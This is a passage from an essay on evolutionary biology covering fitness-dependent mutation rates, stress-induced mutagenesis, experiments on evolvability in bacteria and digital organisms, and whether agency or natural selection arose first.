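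A hypothetical example shows that a change in variance is enough to move a population. Suppose that organisms at every fourth value of h are slightly larger than the others and that size doesn't affect fitness. Let λ be 0.5 for the larger organisms and 3.5 for the rest. After ten lifetimes, the population has peaks at every fourth value of h. The larger types are common only because lineages are slow to leave them. Van Hateren describes the larger types as an implicit goal of these organisms. He adds that such a goal would not last, because a lineage that spends resources on something irrelevant to fitness will lose to one that does not. Evolution can therefore sustain only goals that track fitness.

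### Competitions and likelihood ratios

To test whether selection would favour the extended scheme, van Hateren ran 100 competitions between two populations that shared limited resources. One population adjusted λ according to its estimate, and the other had a fixed λ between 0.5 and 3.5. The adjusting population did better every time. Its lead fluctuated, but after 600 lifetimes it had driven its rival to extinction or was close to doing so. It also did better when the estimates were somewhat wrong, for example when organisms misjudged the maximum possible fitness by 10%.

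Some of the model's assumptions favor the scheme. Making the estimate carries no penalty, and no mutation is lethal in itself. The number of organisms also varies continuously, which amounts to an infinite population, so a promising mutant can never die out by chance.

Van Hateren also calculated how clearly the estimate would leave its mark on a line of descent. For each mutational step along the line, he divided the probability of that step with an adjustable λ by its probability with a fixed λ₀. Multiplying these ratios together gives a likelihood ratio for the whole line. If λ really is adjustable, the natural logarithm of this ratio rises at each step by an average of

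ln(λ₀/λ) + λ²/(2λ₀²) − ½

When λ equals λ₀, the step adds nothing. When λ₀ is 2 and λ is 4, the step adds 0.81, which multiplies the ratio by about 2.2, and ten such steps multiply it by about 3,200. Van Hateren chose the λ₀ that minimized the average final ratio, but the ratios still typically rose to high values, fastest when fitness was low. He takes this to show that the lineage's own estimate partly determines the path it follows, even though every step is random.

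However, the formula has no term for fitness or estimates. If the weather set λ, the ratio would rise in the same way. The calculation therefore measures how easily an observer could detect that λ had varied, and it cannot distinguish a lineage pursuing something from one whose mutation rate changes for another reason.

### Does the loop create genuine goals?

Van Hateren bases his argument for genuine goals on the kind of causation in the loop. The estimate sets the spread of mutations, a random mutation changes fitness, and the new fitness changes the estimate. After many rounds, nobody could separate the deterministic causes from the random ones. He calls this "active causation" and holds that it makes high fitness a real goal of the organisms in the lineage. He extends the argument to behaviour, where random changes in what an organism does take the place of mutations. Here too, simulated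 populations that varied their behaviour more when their estimated fitness was low outcompeted those with a fixed amount of variation.

Selection can favour mutator alleles (gene variants that raise the mutation rate), but he calls this passive because selection acts on them only after the mutations have had their effects. He also thinks that self-maintenance does not give an organism goals, because saying it does means assuming that existing is better than not existing.

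However, the fitness estimate is itself a product of selection. In *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* (2015), van Hateren says that it can evolve "like any other physiological process", and compares it to colour vision. Past selection shaped the estimate through effects that had already occurred, just as it shapes a mutator allele. Unlike the allele, the estimate also responds to present conditions, which makes the lineage goal-directed in the sense that it adjusts what it does as conditions change. But a thermostat is goal-directed in the same sense, and van Hateren does not think that a deterministic mechanism of that kind has goals.

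Van Hateren would reply that a thermostat has no randomness in its loop. But a loop with randomness also governs sand on a vibrating plate. The grains jump about where the plate moves and collect along the lines where it is still. A grain's position controls the spread of its next jump, and the jump changes its position, so chance and determinism are as entangled here as in the model. Yet nobody supposes that the grain's goal is to lie still. Van Hateren could say that a grain has no internal estimate that selection has matched to its fitness. But then having a goal depends on the history of selection, and he had said that ordinary selection yields only as-if goals.

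The last step of the argument also has a gap. Van Hateren says that actively pursuing a goal implies that reaching it is important to the organism. But whether anything is important to the organism is the point in dispute, and he does not let defenders of self-maintenance assume that something is. His model establishes that a lineage's own condition can influence where its random changes accumulate, but not that high fitness matters to the lineage.

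### Mutation under stress

Starvation raised the mutation rate in *E. coli* without favoring useful mutations. John Cairns and colleagues had originally suggested that lactose caused the mutations the cells needed, because cells with a broken gene for using lactose repaired it more often when lactose was present. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* recounts how later experiments, some by Cairns himself, overturned this explanation.

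More than 80% of 787 natural strains of *E. coli* show this kind of stress-induced mutation in the laboratory, according to *Stress-Induced Mutagenesis, Gambler Cells, and Stealth Targeting Antibiotic-Induced Evolution*. *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation* (Grishechkin and Karin, 2026) describes one of the main mechanisms. When growth slows, a regulatory protein called RpoS becomes more active. It reduces the repair of copying errors and increases the production of an error-prone enzyme that copies DNA. If a mutation restores fast growth, the cell's mutation rate usually returns to normal.

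Mutation in *E. coli* resembles van Hateren's loop only in part, because the cells respond to particular kinds of stress rather than to low fitness as such. *The road not taken* (Agashe, 2017) reports work by Maharjan and Ferenci in which shortages of carbon and phosphorus raised the total mutation rate, while other shortages did not. Each shortage also produced its own mixture of mutations, so stress changes the kinds of mutation as well as their number.

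A simple calculation shows why extra mutation under stress could help a population survive. Suppose 1,000 cells face a poison and leave on average half a surviving offspring each. They will produce about 1,000 more cells before they die out. If one new cell in 10,000 carries a mutation that defeats the poison, the chance that at least one appears is about 10%. Now suppose the cells mutate ten times as often, and the extra mutations kill a tenth of their offspring. The population shrinks faster and produces only about 820 more cells, but one in 1,000 of them is now resistant, and the chance of rescue rises to about 56%. In good conditions, the extra mutations would still kill offspring but bring very little benefit. *What is mutation?* makes this case for confining high mutation rates to times of stress, which keeps their benefits and limits the harm.

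Grishechkin and Karin modelled the idea in finite populations of several thousand cells. With a high fixed mutation rate, a population adapted quickly but stayed some way from the best type because harmful mutations kept pushing it away. With a low fixed rate, it got closer but took much longer. Under the best rule they found, cells mutate very little when they grow fast and, below a certain growth rate, mutate more the slower they grow. Populations following this rule adapted quickly and got close to the best type, so van Hateren's result does not depend on an infinite population.

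But the rule had to be tuned to the strength of selection. When selection became twice as strong, a population that kept its old rule adapted slowly and ended up further from the best type than one with a rule suited to the new conditions. Populations coped better when the rule itself could evolve, with random changes keeping some variety in how strongly different cells responded so that selection could find a better setting after each change.

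None of this settles whether stress-induced mutation evolved because it helps bacteria adapt. *Stress-Induced Mutagenesis, Gambler Cells* treats differences in its strength between strains from different habitats as a sign of selection. But Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, write that no study has convincingly demonstrated direct selection for evolvability here. One alternative explanation is that selection usually lowers mutation rates but cannot remove defects whose effects on survival are too small to outweigh chance. If a cell uses an enzyme only in emergencies, selection has few chances to make the enzyme accurate. Extra mutations under stress might then be a side effect of inaccurate DNA repair.

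### Why selection for evolvability is weak

A mutation that only changes how well a lineage can evolve gives its first carrier no advantage. It spreads only if it remains in the same genome as useful mutations that arise later. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, illustrates this difficulty with mutator alleles, which raise the mutation rate. In a new environment, a mutator may produce a beneficial mutation and spread along with it. Once the population has adapted, most new mutations are harmful, and selection starts to remove the mutator. In species that exchange genes often, the mutator may also become separated from the beneficial mutation it helped produce.

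A mutation can avoid this problem if it is also immediately useful. Wagner describes an experiment in which his group selected *E. coli* cells for the brightness of a yellow fluorescent protein. In some populations they kept only the brightest 20% of the yellow cells, and in others they kept every cell that glowed yellow. After four rounds, they began selecting all the populations for green light. Green evolved faster in the populations that had been strongly selected for yellow. Some of the mutations that had spread in those populations made the protein fold more reliably, which made it brighter and let it tolerate further mutations. According to Wagner, this tolerance accounted for more than three-quarters of each mutation's benefit for later adaptation.

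### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tried to select for evolvability itself. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that takes two forms in unshaken tubes of broth. One form produces cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once the mat forms, mutants that live in it without producing cellulose have an advantage. When these mutants grow on their own, they use up the oxygen in the broth, which gives an advantage to new mutants that produce cellulose and reach the surface.

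The researchers started each tube with a single type and gave it six days to produce mutants without cellulose, or three days to produce mutants with it. They spread a sample on a plate, looked for a colony of the required form, and used one such colony to start the next tube. Because everything in the new tube descended from that colony, the lineage had to produce the other form again by new mutation. The lineages competed in four groups of eight, called metapopulations. If a lineage failed to produce the required form, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same group.

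The four metapopulations had different fates.

| Metapopulation | What happened | Mutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Descendants of a lineage with a broken DNA repair gene (*mutS*) took over | About 300 times higher across the genome |
| B | One lineage with a repeated DNA sequence took over | Unchanged across the genome; about 10,000 times higher in one gene |
| C | Descendants of a lineage with another broken repair gene (*uvrD*) took over | About 350 times higher across the genome |
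| D | Mass extinction at the 48th switch | No mutator lineage took over |

In metapopulations A and C, selection had raised the mutation rate across the whole genome, which was a crude solution. Metapopulation B went through 80 switches, and Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes along its lineages. Many lineages acquired mutations that left them unable to switch again. Over time, switching came to depend on one gene, which accounted for 306 of 520 switches. In 186 of these, the bacteria had gained or lost copies of the seven-letter DNA sequence GGTGCCC near the start of the gene.

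The gene encodes a protein that breaks down a signal for making cellulose. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift every later triplet and ruin the protein. The signal then builds up, and the cell produces cellulose. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene and stops cellulose production. Adding two more copies also repairs it, because 21 extra letters make seven triplets. These changes happen easily because the copying machinery can slip from one repeat to the next when a DNA sequence occurs several times in a row, and it slips more often when there are more repeats.

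Earlier mutations had prepared the gene for this. Some had weakened the protein, which turned cellulose production on. Others had then made the cell read the gene more actively, so it made more of the weakened protein and turned cellulose production off again. By the time the successful lineage began to spread, the gene had undergone 24 mutations, and the cell was reading it about 30 times as actively as its ancestor did. Actively read DNA is more prone to copying errors, and the gene's slippage rate had already tripled. One extra copy of the repeat raised the rate another 150-fold, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times the original.

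This history avoids the weakness of second-order selection, because each mutation helped its carriers immediately by giving them the form favored at the time. The mutations differed in which later changes they made easier, and this difference showed up only in which lineages survived. Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times more likely to survive the next switch than those that had switched by another mutation. As switching by repeats became common, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

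Quick switching also had a side benefit. When a lineage stopped producing cellulose by changing the number of repeats, it picked up a second mutation in 21% of cases, compared with 6% for other kinds of switch. This is probably because cells that switch early have more time to adapt to their new way of life. Several of the second mutations were useful in their own right.

In a follow-up experiment, 32 lineages started from a type with one extra copy, with populations 30 times smaller and only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed at the second. The surviving lineages had gained copies instead. After ten switches, they averaged eight extra copies, and some had 16.

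### How special were the conditions?

The experiment depended on the same two demands recurring and on the replacement rule. Without that rule, all four metapopulations would have died out early, even though each round of growth favoured the right mutants. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and say that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in natural populations. The founding bacteria came from a similar earlier experiment and already carried about nine mutations each. The local switch took over in only one of the four metapopulations. The follow-up reproduced the later expansion of the repeats many times, but it started from a type that already had the first duplication.

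*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability can be a target of selection. That is fair for a laboratory in which failure to produce the other form means extinction, but the experiment doesn't show how often such conditions occur in nature. Pélabon and colleagues cite it as the kind of work the field needs, but still call for rigorous tests at the level of genomes, populations and species.

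Disease-causing bacteria are the best candidates. Many have contingency loci, genes with repeats that mutate very easily, which affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings. A host's immune system learns to attack one form of the bacterium, and mutants with a different form survive. Often only a few cells get through, so the survivors must produce new variety, much as in the tubes. Contingency loci closely resemble what evolved in metapopulation B, and Barnett and colleagues take their abundance in such bacteria as evidence that selection on lineages happens outside the laboratory.

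### Genomes that store the past

The same effect appears in simulations that have no rule for replacing whole lineages. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in Avida, the world of self-copying programs in which the path-following counter evolved. Two environments rewarded different sets of logical tasks, and each penalised most of what the other rewarded. Some populations switched between the two environments about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, while others had an environment that stayed the same or changed at random.

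After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and made every possible version of it with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They then counted the mutants perfectly suited to the *other* environment. Programs from a constant environment typically had one such mutant, and programs from randomly changing environments had 16. Programs had about 4,600 when the two environments alternated every 300 generations, and about 45,800, or 1.5% of all the mutants, when they alternated every 30.

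The likely explanation is that the lineages settled near a border between two kinds of program. Each time the environment changed, the first lineages to produce a suitable mutant took over, and these tended to be lineages already close to the border. Their descendants inherited that position. Frequent change seems to matter here. *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (2026) finds in another model that rare changes favour types that keep their form when they mutate, while frequent changes favour types that readily mutate into something else. But change can also be too fast. In Avida, populations whose environment switched every 30 generations adapted faster than those whose environment switched every 3.

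The effect is not universal. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated gene networks that had to alternate between two patterns, using 105 different pairs of patterns. For some pairs, the populations evolved to need only a few mutations to switch. For others, they evolved networks that could develop either pattern depending on the starting conditions, so switching no longer required mutations. Sometimes evolving towards one pattern left a population poorly able to evolve the other.

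### Behaviour that changes later selection

Organisms can also influence their evolution without changing their mutations. In the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896, organisms first learn a behaviour, and selection then favours heritable differences that make it easier. Suppose that birds on an island have to learn to open a new kind of nut, which is available for 120 days, and that learning takes 60. A bird that inherits a slight tendency to hammer at nuts, and so learns in 50 days, can eat them for 70 days instead of 60. If the birds could not learn, those with this tendency would still be unable to open the nuts, and selection would not favour it. Over many generations, the birds may come to need less and less learning.

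Learning can also slow evolution down. If every bird could master the nuts in an hour, a head start would give almost no advantage. Pélabon and colleagues describe the idea that evolutionary change starts with flexible development or behaviour as controversial and hard to test. When biologists move organisms between habitats, the individuals' changes in response generally match the inherited differences between the populations, but this does not show that the individual changes came first.

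In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings and so change which heritable differences are useful. A beaver's dam makes a pond, where swimming well is an advantage. Similarly, each form of the bacteria in Barnett's tubes created conditions in which mutants of the other form did better. Van Hateren counts such feedback as passive because it doesn't regulate the amount of random change. It also doesn't bias variation, since a dam affects which mutations spread among beavers but not which ones occur.

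### Memory or foresight?

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), a statement about Barnett's experiment, is headed "Adaptation with foresight". The research paper is more careful, and says that mutation in the evolved bacteria appears to anticipate change. The repeats slip because of how they are arranged, whether or not the other form will be useful next. If the researchers had stopped alternating their demands, the cells would have kept producing the other form. So these are still chance mutations. Selection changed which mutations are likely, and the change suits demands that lineages had already met.

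Kumawat and colleagues tested the limits of this kind of memory by moving their evolved programs to an environment with 127 new tasks. Among programs that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate, those from alternating environments did no better than the others, although they were very good at returning to previously useful forms. Programs with a higher mutation rate learned more of the new tasks, whether they had evolved that rate or the researchers had set it. A stock of formerly useful mutants helps when past conditions return, and a high mutation rate helps somewhat in unfamiliar conditions, but neither contains information about an environment the lineage has never encountered. Van Hateren likewise says that his own scheme has no real foresight and relies on statistical knowledge from past selection.

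### Who benefits?

Mutating more can help a stressed cell's lineage, but it does not usually help the cell itself. In the example of the poisoned cells, extra mutation lowered the average number of surviving offspring from 0.5 to 0.45 but raised the chance that some descendants would survive from 10% to 56%. Likewise, the repeats in metapopulation B gave a cell no advantage as long as its present form was the right one, but they helped its descendants in the next tube.

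If steered variation serves a goal, the goal seems to belong to the lineage. But a lineage is a poor candidate for an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because it does not determine for itself what belongs to it. In the experiment, the researchers decided what counted as a lineage, when it had died and which survivor would replace it. Outside the laboratory, a lineage has no parts that work to hold it together, and its members often compete with one another. Van Hateren refers to the goals of "the organisms of a lineage", which does not distinguish the organisms' goals from the lineage's. The behavioural version of his model fits organisms better, because the animal that tries something new when it is hungry is also the one that gets to eat.

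## Which came first, agency or natural selection?

The experiments on evolving bacteria all began with living cells, which could already feed, repair themselves and divide. In the evolutionary simulations, the programmers built in the copying. So none of this work had to explain where the first reproducing things came from. Some biologists and philosophers argue that natural selection can't be the original source of agency, because it needs agents to get started.

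The argument that agency came first has three steps. Natural selection requires things that reproduce. Anything that reproduces must do work to keep itself going, or it would fall apart before it left offspring. Doing that work is already a basic form of agency. If all three steps are right, selection could improve agents, for example by giving a cell the means to move toward sugar, but it could not have produced the first one.

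In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue that selection requires more variants than can survive, and that producing the surplus takes metabolic work. They call the question of whether that work is a result of evolution or a condition for it a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", and think Pittendrigh's word "teleonomic" only avoids it.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reach the same conclusion by asking where goals come from. In reinforcement learning, a program learns whatever behaviour earns the most numerical reward. An engineer writes the rule for the reward, so the program's standard of success comes from outside it. No engineer sets an animal's rewards. Food rewards an animal because its body has set points, such as a normal level of blood sugar, and eating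 brings it back towards them. Evolution produced these set points, but evolution requires things that survive and replicate. Hamidi and Deacon think these things must already maintain themselves against matter's general tendency towards disorder, so their explanation of goals ends in physics.

This chain establishes that evolution has preconditions, which nobody disputes, but not that agency is one of them. A precondition need not resemble what it makes possible, just as oxygen does not resemble the fire that needs it. The argument works only if selection requires self-maintaining things and those things count as agents.

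### Reproducers and organizational closure

The biologist Johannes Jaeger defends the first of these claims in detail, using the philosopher James Griesemer's distinction between replicators and reproducers. A copy of a replicator, such as a stretch of DNA, has the same form as the original but can consist entirely of new material. A reproducer makes its offspring partly out of its own body, and the offspring must develop before they can reproduce. A dividing cell is a reproducer because each daughter cell starts with some of its mother's membrane and enzymes, and must grow and copy its DNA before it can divide.

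Jaeger argues that replicators cannot evolve unless they are part of a reproducer. One reason is a problem that the chemist Manfred Eigen raised in the 1970s. If q is the chance of copying one letter of a sequence correctly, a sequence of L letters comes out perfect with probability q^L. If each molecule leaves σ copies before it breaks down, the original sequence lasts only if

σq^L > 1, or L < ln σ / (−ln q)

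With 99% copying accuracy per letter and ten copies per molecule, the limit on sequence length is about 229 letters. Sequences need error-correcting enzymes to exceed this limit, but 229 letters are too few to encode such enzymes.

Another possible starting point is a network of chemicals that speed up one another's production. Such a network has no long sequence to corrupt. But Jaeger thinks it varies too little for selection to work, because it tends to settle into the same mixture each time. On this view, only a developing organism is both stable and variable enough to evolve.

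According to Jaeger, organizational closure keeps an organism going. In a system with closure, each part depends on the others for its continued existence. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up, but it decays in time and the cell has to replace it. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, make the new enzyme, and the cell needs other enzymes to make ribosomes. The cell still takes in food and gives off waste, so "closure" does not mean isolation. A car engine lacks closure because, although its parts need one another to run, none of them makes or repairs another.

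Closure has to continue through reproduction. An egg cell is both a product of the mother's organization and the beginning of the offspring's, and if the organization lapsed in between, there would be no offspring. Jaeger adds that a system with closure helps determine its own exchanges with its surroundings, and counts this as agency. (Some who hold this view make the further claim that closure gives organisms goals and norms.) So everything that can evolve by natural selection either is an agent or has agents among its parts.

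The second half of that conclusion covers cases like viruses, which evolve even though a virus particle does not maintain itself. Jaeger argues that a virus can evolve only as part of the life cycle of its host, which makes the virus's components and keeps up the conditions in which they assemble.

In Jaeger's account, development and reproduction had to arise together, so the first agents would have appeared at the same time as the first selection. This still means that something other than selection must have made the first agents.

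### The autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a candidate called the autogen, a theoretical model of a virus-like particle that needs no host. It combines two chemical processes that each stop when left alone.

The first is reciprocal catalysis, in which molecule A speeds up the formation of B, and B speeds up the formation of A. Let a and b be their concentrations, S the concentration of raw material, k the strength of the catalysis and r the rate at which the molecules drift away. A simple version of the process is

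da/dt = kSb − ra  
db/dt = kSa − rb

Adding the two equations gives the growth of the total, n = a + b:

dn/dt = (kS − r)n

Suppose S starts at three times r/k. The catalysts multiply at first, but this uses up raw material. Once two-thirds of it is gone, they drift away as fast as they form, and after that they dwindle.

The second process is self-assembly. Shell molecules fit together to form a closed container, as the proteins in a virus's coat do. A growing shell uses up the loose molecules around it, so it may stop growing before it closes.

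Suppose the reaction between A and B also produces shell molecules as a by-product. Deacon and García-Valdecasas explain that these should tend to form shells around the catalysts, because shells grow best where there are most loose shell molecules, which is where catalysis is fastest. The shell keeps A and B from drifting apart. It also cuts them off from the raw material outside, so the reaction stops before it has used everything up. The result is an inert particle that contains what it needs to start again.

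If the shell breaks where there is raw material, the catalysts produce more shell molecules, and a new shell closes around them. If the contents spread out before it closes, two or more shells may form, each with catalysts inside. The autogen has then reproduced. No gene or template controls any of this. Hamidi and Deacon think that molecules like RNA came later and took over preserving an organization that already existed.

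If autogens formed on the early Earth, they would have come before cumulative selection, since chance would have brought the right chemicals together. It is less clear whether they would have been agents. Hamidi and Deacon think so, because an autogen makes its own boundary and can succeed or fail at persisting. They also think it meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency.

It is fair to claim that an autogen has a boundary, but doubtful that it meets the other requirements for agency. A closed autogen does nothing until something from outside breaks it. Its reaction builds the wall that ends the reaction, so it changes the conditions of its own exchange with its surroundings, as the definition requires. But a lake does something similar when it freezes over and the ice slows the loss of heat from the water below. Barandiaran and colleagues also require a system to regulate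 its exchanges by its own standard. An autogen closes when enough shell molecules are nearby, whether or not it would do better to stay open longer.

### RNA that evolved in a test tube

The claim that selection needs self-maintaining things is easier to test. Qβ is a virus that infects *E. coli*. Its genes are made of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called a replicase copies them. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, but no cells. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube of replicase and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers, gradually shortening the interval to 5 minutes to favour the RNA that multiplied fastest.

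The RNA no longer had to infect anything, and after the fourth transfer the tubes stopped producing infectious RNA. By the 74th transfer, the molecules had lost 83% of their length. RNA production was 2.6 times as fast as with the original virus RNA, and since each molecule was 17% as long, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17).

Selection had favoured other traits besides shortness. Random fragments of the virus's RNA cannot complete a round of copying, so the survivors must have kept whatever the replicase needs to recognise them. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes another experiment by Spiegelman's group, in which the tubes contained a little ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and become more resistant to the dye.

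*The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* treats Spiegelman's work as the first direct proof that evolution is a necessary consequence of copying with errors. The RNA in his test tubes evolved, even though a strand of RNA there does not feed or repair itself and few people would call it an agent.

The obvious objection is that the RNA did not really reproduce. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that a replicase from infected bacteria copied it. Eigen later obtained replicating RNA from a mixture that initially contained no RNA, but according to *Viruses and Evolution* this still required the replicase. Jaeger could therefore argue that living things supplied everything important in the test tube, as he does about viruses.

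But the RNA would have evolved in the same way if a chemist had built the same enzyme from simple ingredients. The tube also contained no cells, so unless the experimenters count as part of the system, the experiment is a counterexample to the claim that whatever evolves is an agent or contains one.

Selection that relies on replicases is not a counterexample to the historical claim that agency came first, because there were no replicases on Earth before life. For selection to have come first, something lifeless must have done the copying, and perhaps only self-maintaining things could copy anything at that time.

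### Could RNA copy itself?

Some strands of RNA fold up and act as enzymes, so RNA might have copied itself. The difficulty has been size. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* describes an RNA enzyme from 2013 that could build strands of more than 200 letters, longer than itself, but could not copy its own sequence. An enzyme of that length is also unlikely to turn up by chance, because there are more possible sequences of 200 letters than atoms in the observable universe.

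Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found a much smaller RNA enzyme, the 45-letter QT45, in pools of random sequences. A set with one molecule of each possible 45-letter sequence would weigh about 30 tonnes, which is a large amount of RNA for a laboratory but a small amount for a planet. The researchers conclude that RNA enzymes of this kind are more common among possible sequences than chemists had thought.

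To copy RNA, an enzyme first builds a complementary strand and then uses that strand to build a copy of the original. QT45 can do both steps in ice, from pieces of RNA three letters long. Each step had a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days, and Labmate Online's *Tiny self-replicating RNA offers clues to life's origins* reports that the team has not yet combined them into a full cycle. In the first step, QT45 got 94.1% of letters right. At that rate, about one in 15 complete complementary strands would have no errors (0.941^45 ≈ 0.065). *Brave new RNA world(s)* describes this as partial self-copying and suggests such systems may still be far from open-ended evolution.

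QT45 weakens an objection from Hamidi and Deacon, who call the chance appearance of a self-copying molecule a near-miracle and add that a sequence is useless without something to read it. A short RNA enzyme is much more likely to arise by chance than a long one, and an RNA that copies RNA is both the sequence and the reader. The autogen also needs some luck, because its catalysts must produce a by-product that forms shells of a suitable size. Chemists may eventually be able to say which accident is more likely, but so far they have made neither an autogen nor an RNA that can keep itself going without outside help.

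### Self-copying programs from random code

Researchers have watched copying begin on a computer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each as a program in a very simple language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as "copy a byte" or "go back to the start of the loop". In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the two halves. A program could write over its partner or itself. The researchers set no task and gave no rewards.

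In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves onto their partners took over within 16,000 rounds. These self-copiers were probably not there from the beginning. When the researchers planted one hand-written self-copier at the start of runs that lasted 128 rounds, it took over in 22% of them, but without this addition, takeovers happened in only three of 1,000 such runs. With no random mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, takeovers happened in about half of the long runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

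*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), from the same team at Google, has since revised this. The first study could detect self-copiers only once they had taken over. For the second, the team built a test that runs a single program repeatedly next to random bytes and checks how much of it gets copied. They could then count how many programs they had to test before the first self-copier appeared.

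| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

With a suitable mix of bytes, pure chance produces self-copiers faster than interaction does. They can still spread only by interacting, because a program on its own has nothing to copy itself onto.

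Whether self-copiers arise from random code depends heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. None arose from random code in billions of executions, although planted ones often took over quickly. The researchers suspect that length is a large part of the reason none arose, much as it is with RNA.

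Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied what happens after copying begins. They used about half a million random 32-byte programs in the code of a real processor, the Z80. Before each round, every program had to calculate the value of a polynomial. Those that got it right were certain to be selected for pairing, while the others had a 30% chance. A program that answered correctly still had to copy itself.

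The first self-copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. They were later replaced by a more compact kind that copied itself with only a few bytes and could carry a solution in the rest. When the researchers reduced a program's chance of being paired if its calculations were long, the programs evolved to tell the calculation test apart from a meeting with another program, and to run fewer instructions during the test. Their behaviour then depended on circumstances, which is roughly the requirement for an agent in artificial intelligence textbooks. This behaviour evolved from random bytes, through programs that did little except copy themselves.

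None of these programs maintains itself. The computer preserves every byte until something changes it, and supplies the energy for every operation. It also copies accurately, and in Cicala's version each program had only a 1 in 64 chance per round of a random change to one byte. Durability and accurate copying are the hard part in chemistry, but here the researchers provided them. The programs are therefore weak evidence about how life began. They are much better evidence that selection can act on things that do not maintain themselves, as long as something else preserves them for long enough.

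### Selection without copies

A weaker kind of selection requires no reproduction. Suppose two kinds of droplet form in a pond at the same rate, but one lasts ten days and the other lasts one day. After a while, about 91% of the droplets will be the durable kind, although no droplet has offspring. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite work by Martin Nowak and Hisashi Ohtsuki on selection before replication. If such selection counts as natural selection, even the first step of the circularity argument is false.

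Sorting by persistence would not get very far, though. A durable droplet might change in a way that made it more durable still, but the improvement would be lost when the droplet broke up. A replicator that has left a million copies has a million chances of a further improvement, and the loss of any one copy hardly matters. Sorting by persistence could make the ingredients of a replicator or an autogen more common, but selection needs copies to build something as complicated as a bacterium's steering.

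### Which step fails?

So the first step holds for any selection that builds complex things. But the second step, that whatever reproduces must maintain itself, fails. Spiegelman's RNA and the self-copying programs did not maintain themselves, yet selection acted on both.

Jaeger's argument is more convincing as a claim about how far evolution can go. Spiegelman's RNA mostly got simpler, and Eigen's limit explains why sequences copied without proofreading have trouble becoming long. The programs became more sophisticated, but they had accurate copying from the start. Perhaps only self-maintaining organisms can evolve into anything very complex outside a computer.

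Even if this is true, selection may have helped to produce the first agents. Suppose that short replicators became trapped in droplets, and that droplets whose contents worked well together grew and split more often. Selection among droplets could then preserve combinations that would have been lost in open water. Jaeger himself refers to models in which selection among compartments overcomes Eigen's error problem. Each improvement in copying would help a droplet maintain itself slightly better, which would improve copying further. Self-maintenance would then have evolved gradually under selection, so the first agent need not have arisen all at once.

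The third step depends on what "agency" requires, which is disputed. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, surveys the definitions and suggests that a cluster of overlapping ones may be more useful than a sharp boundary. In a definition he considers typical, an agent helps to maintain itself by regulating its behavior in response to its conditions. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, are stricter. They argue that persistence is not enough, since flames and hurricanes also persist, and they distinguish agency from both autonomy and goal-directedness. In their account, an autonomous system regenerates its own organization, but an agent must also adjust its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.

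| | Can selection act on it? | Does it rebuild itself? | Does it adjust its behaviour to its own needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA in Spiegelman's tubes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-copying program | Yes | No | No |
| Autogen | In theory | In theory | Doubtful |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a system only has to copy itself to be an agent, then a working version of QT45 would be one. Agency would come before selection, but only because "agent" would mean the same thing as "replicator". If an agent has to rebuild itself, the order is an open historical question that depends on whether something like an autogen or something like QT45 appeared first.

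If agency requires a system to adjust its behavior to its own needs, selection probably came first in either case. An autogen has no sensors and can do only one thing, so it would have to evolve before it could respond to its surroundings as a bacterium does. Deacon and García-Valdecasas expect that autogens could evolve more complex forms of self-repair, so on this stricter definition, selection turns non-agents into agents in their account too.

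## How did simple steering become deliberate choice?

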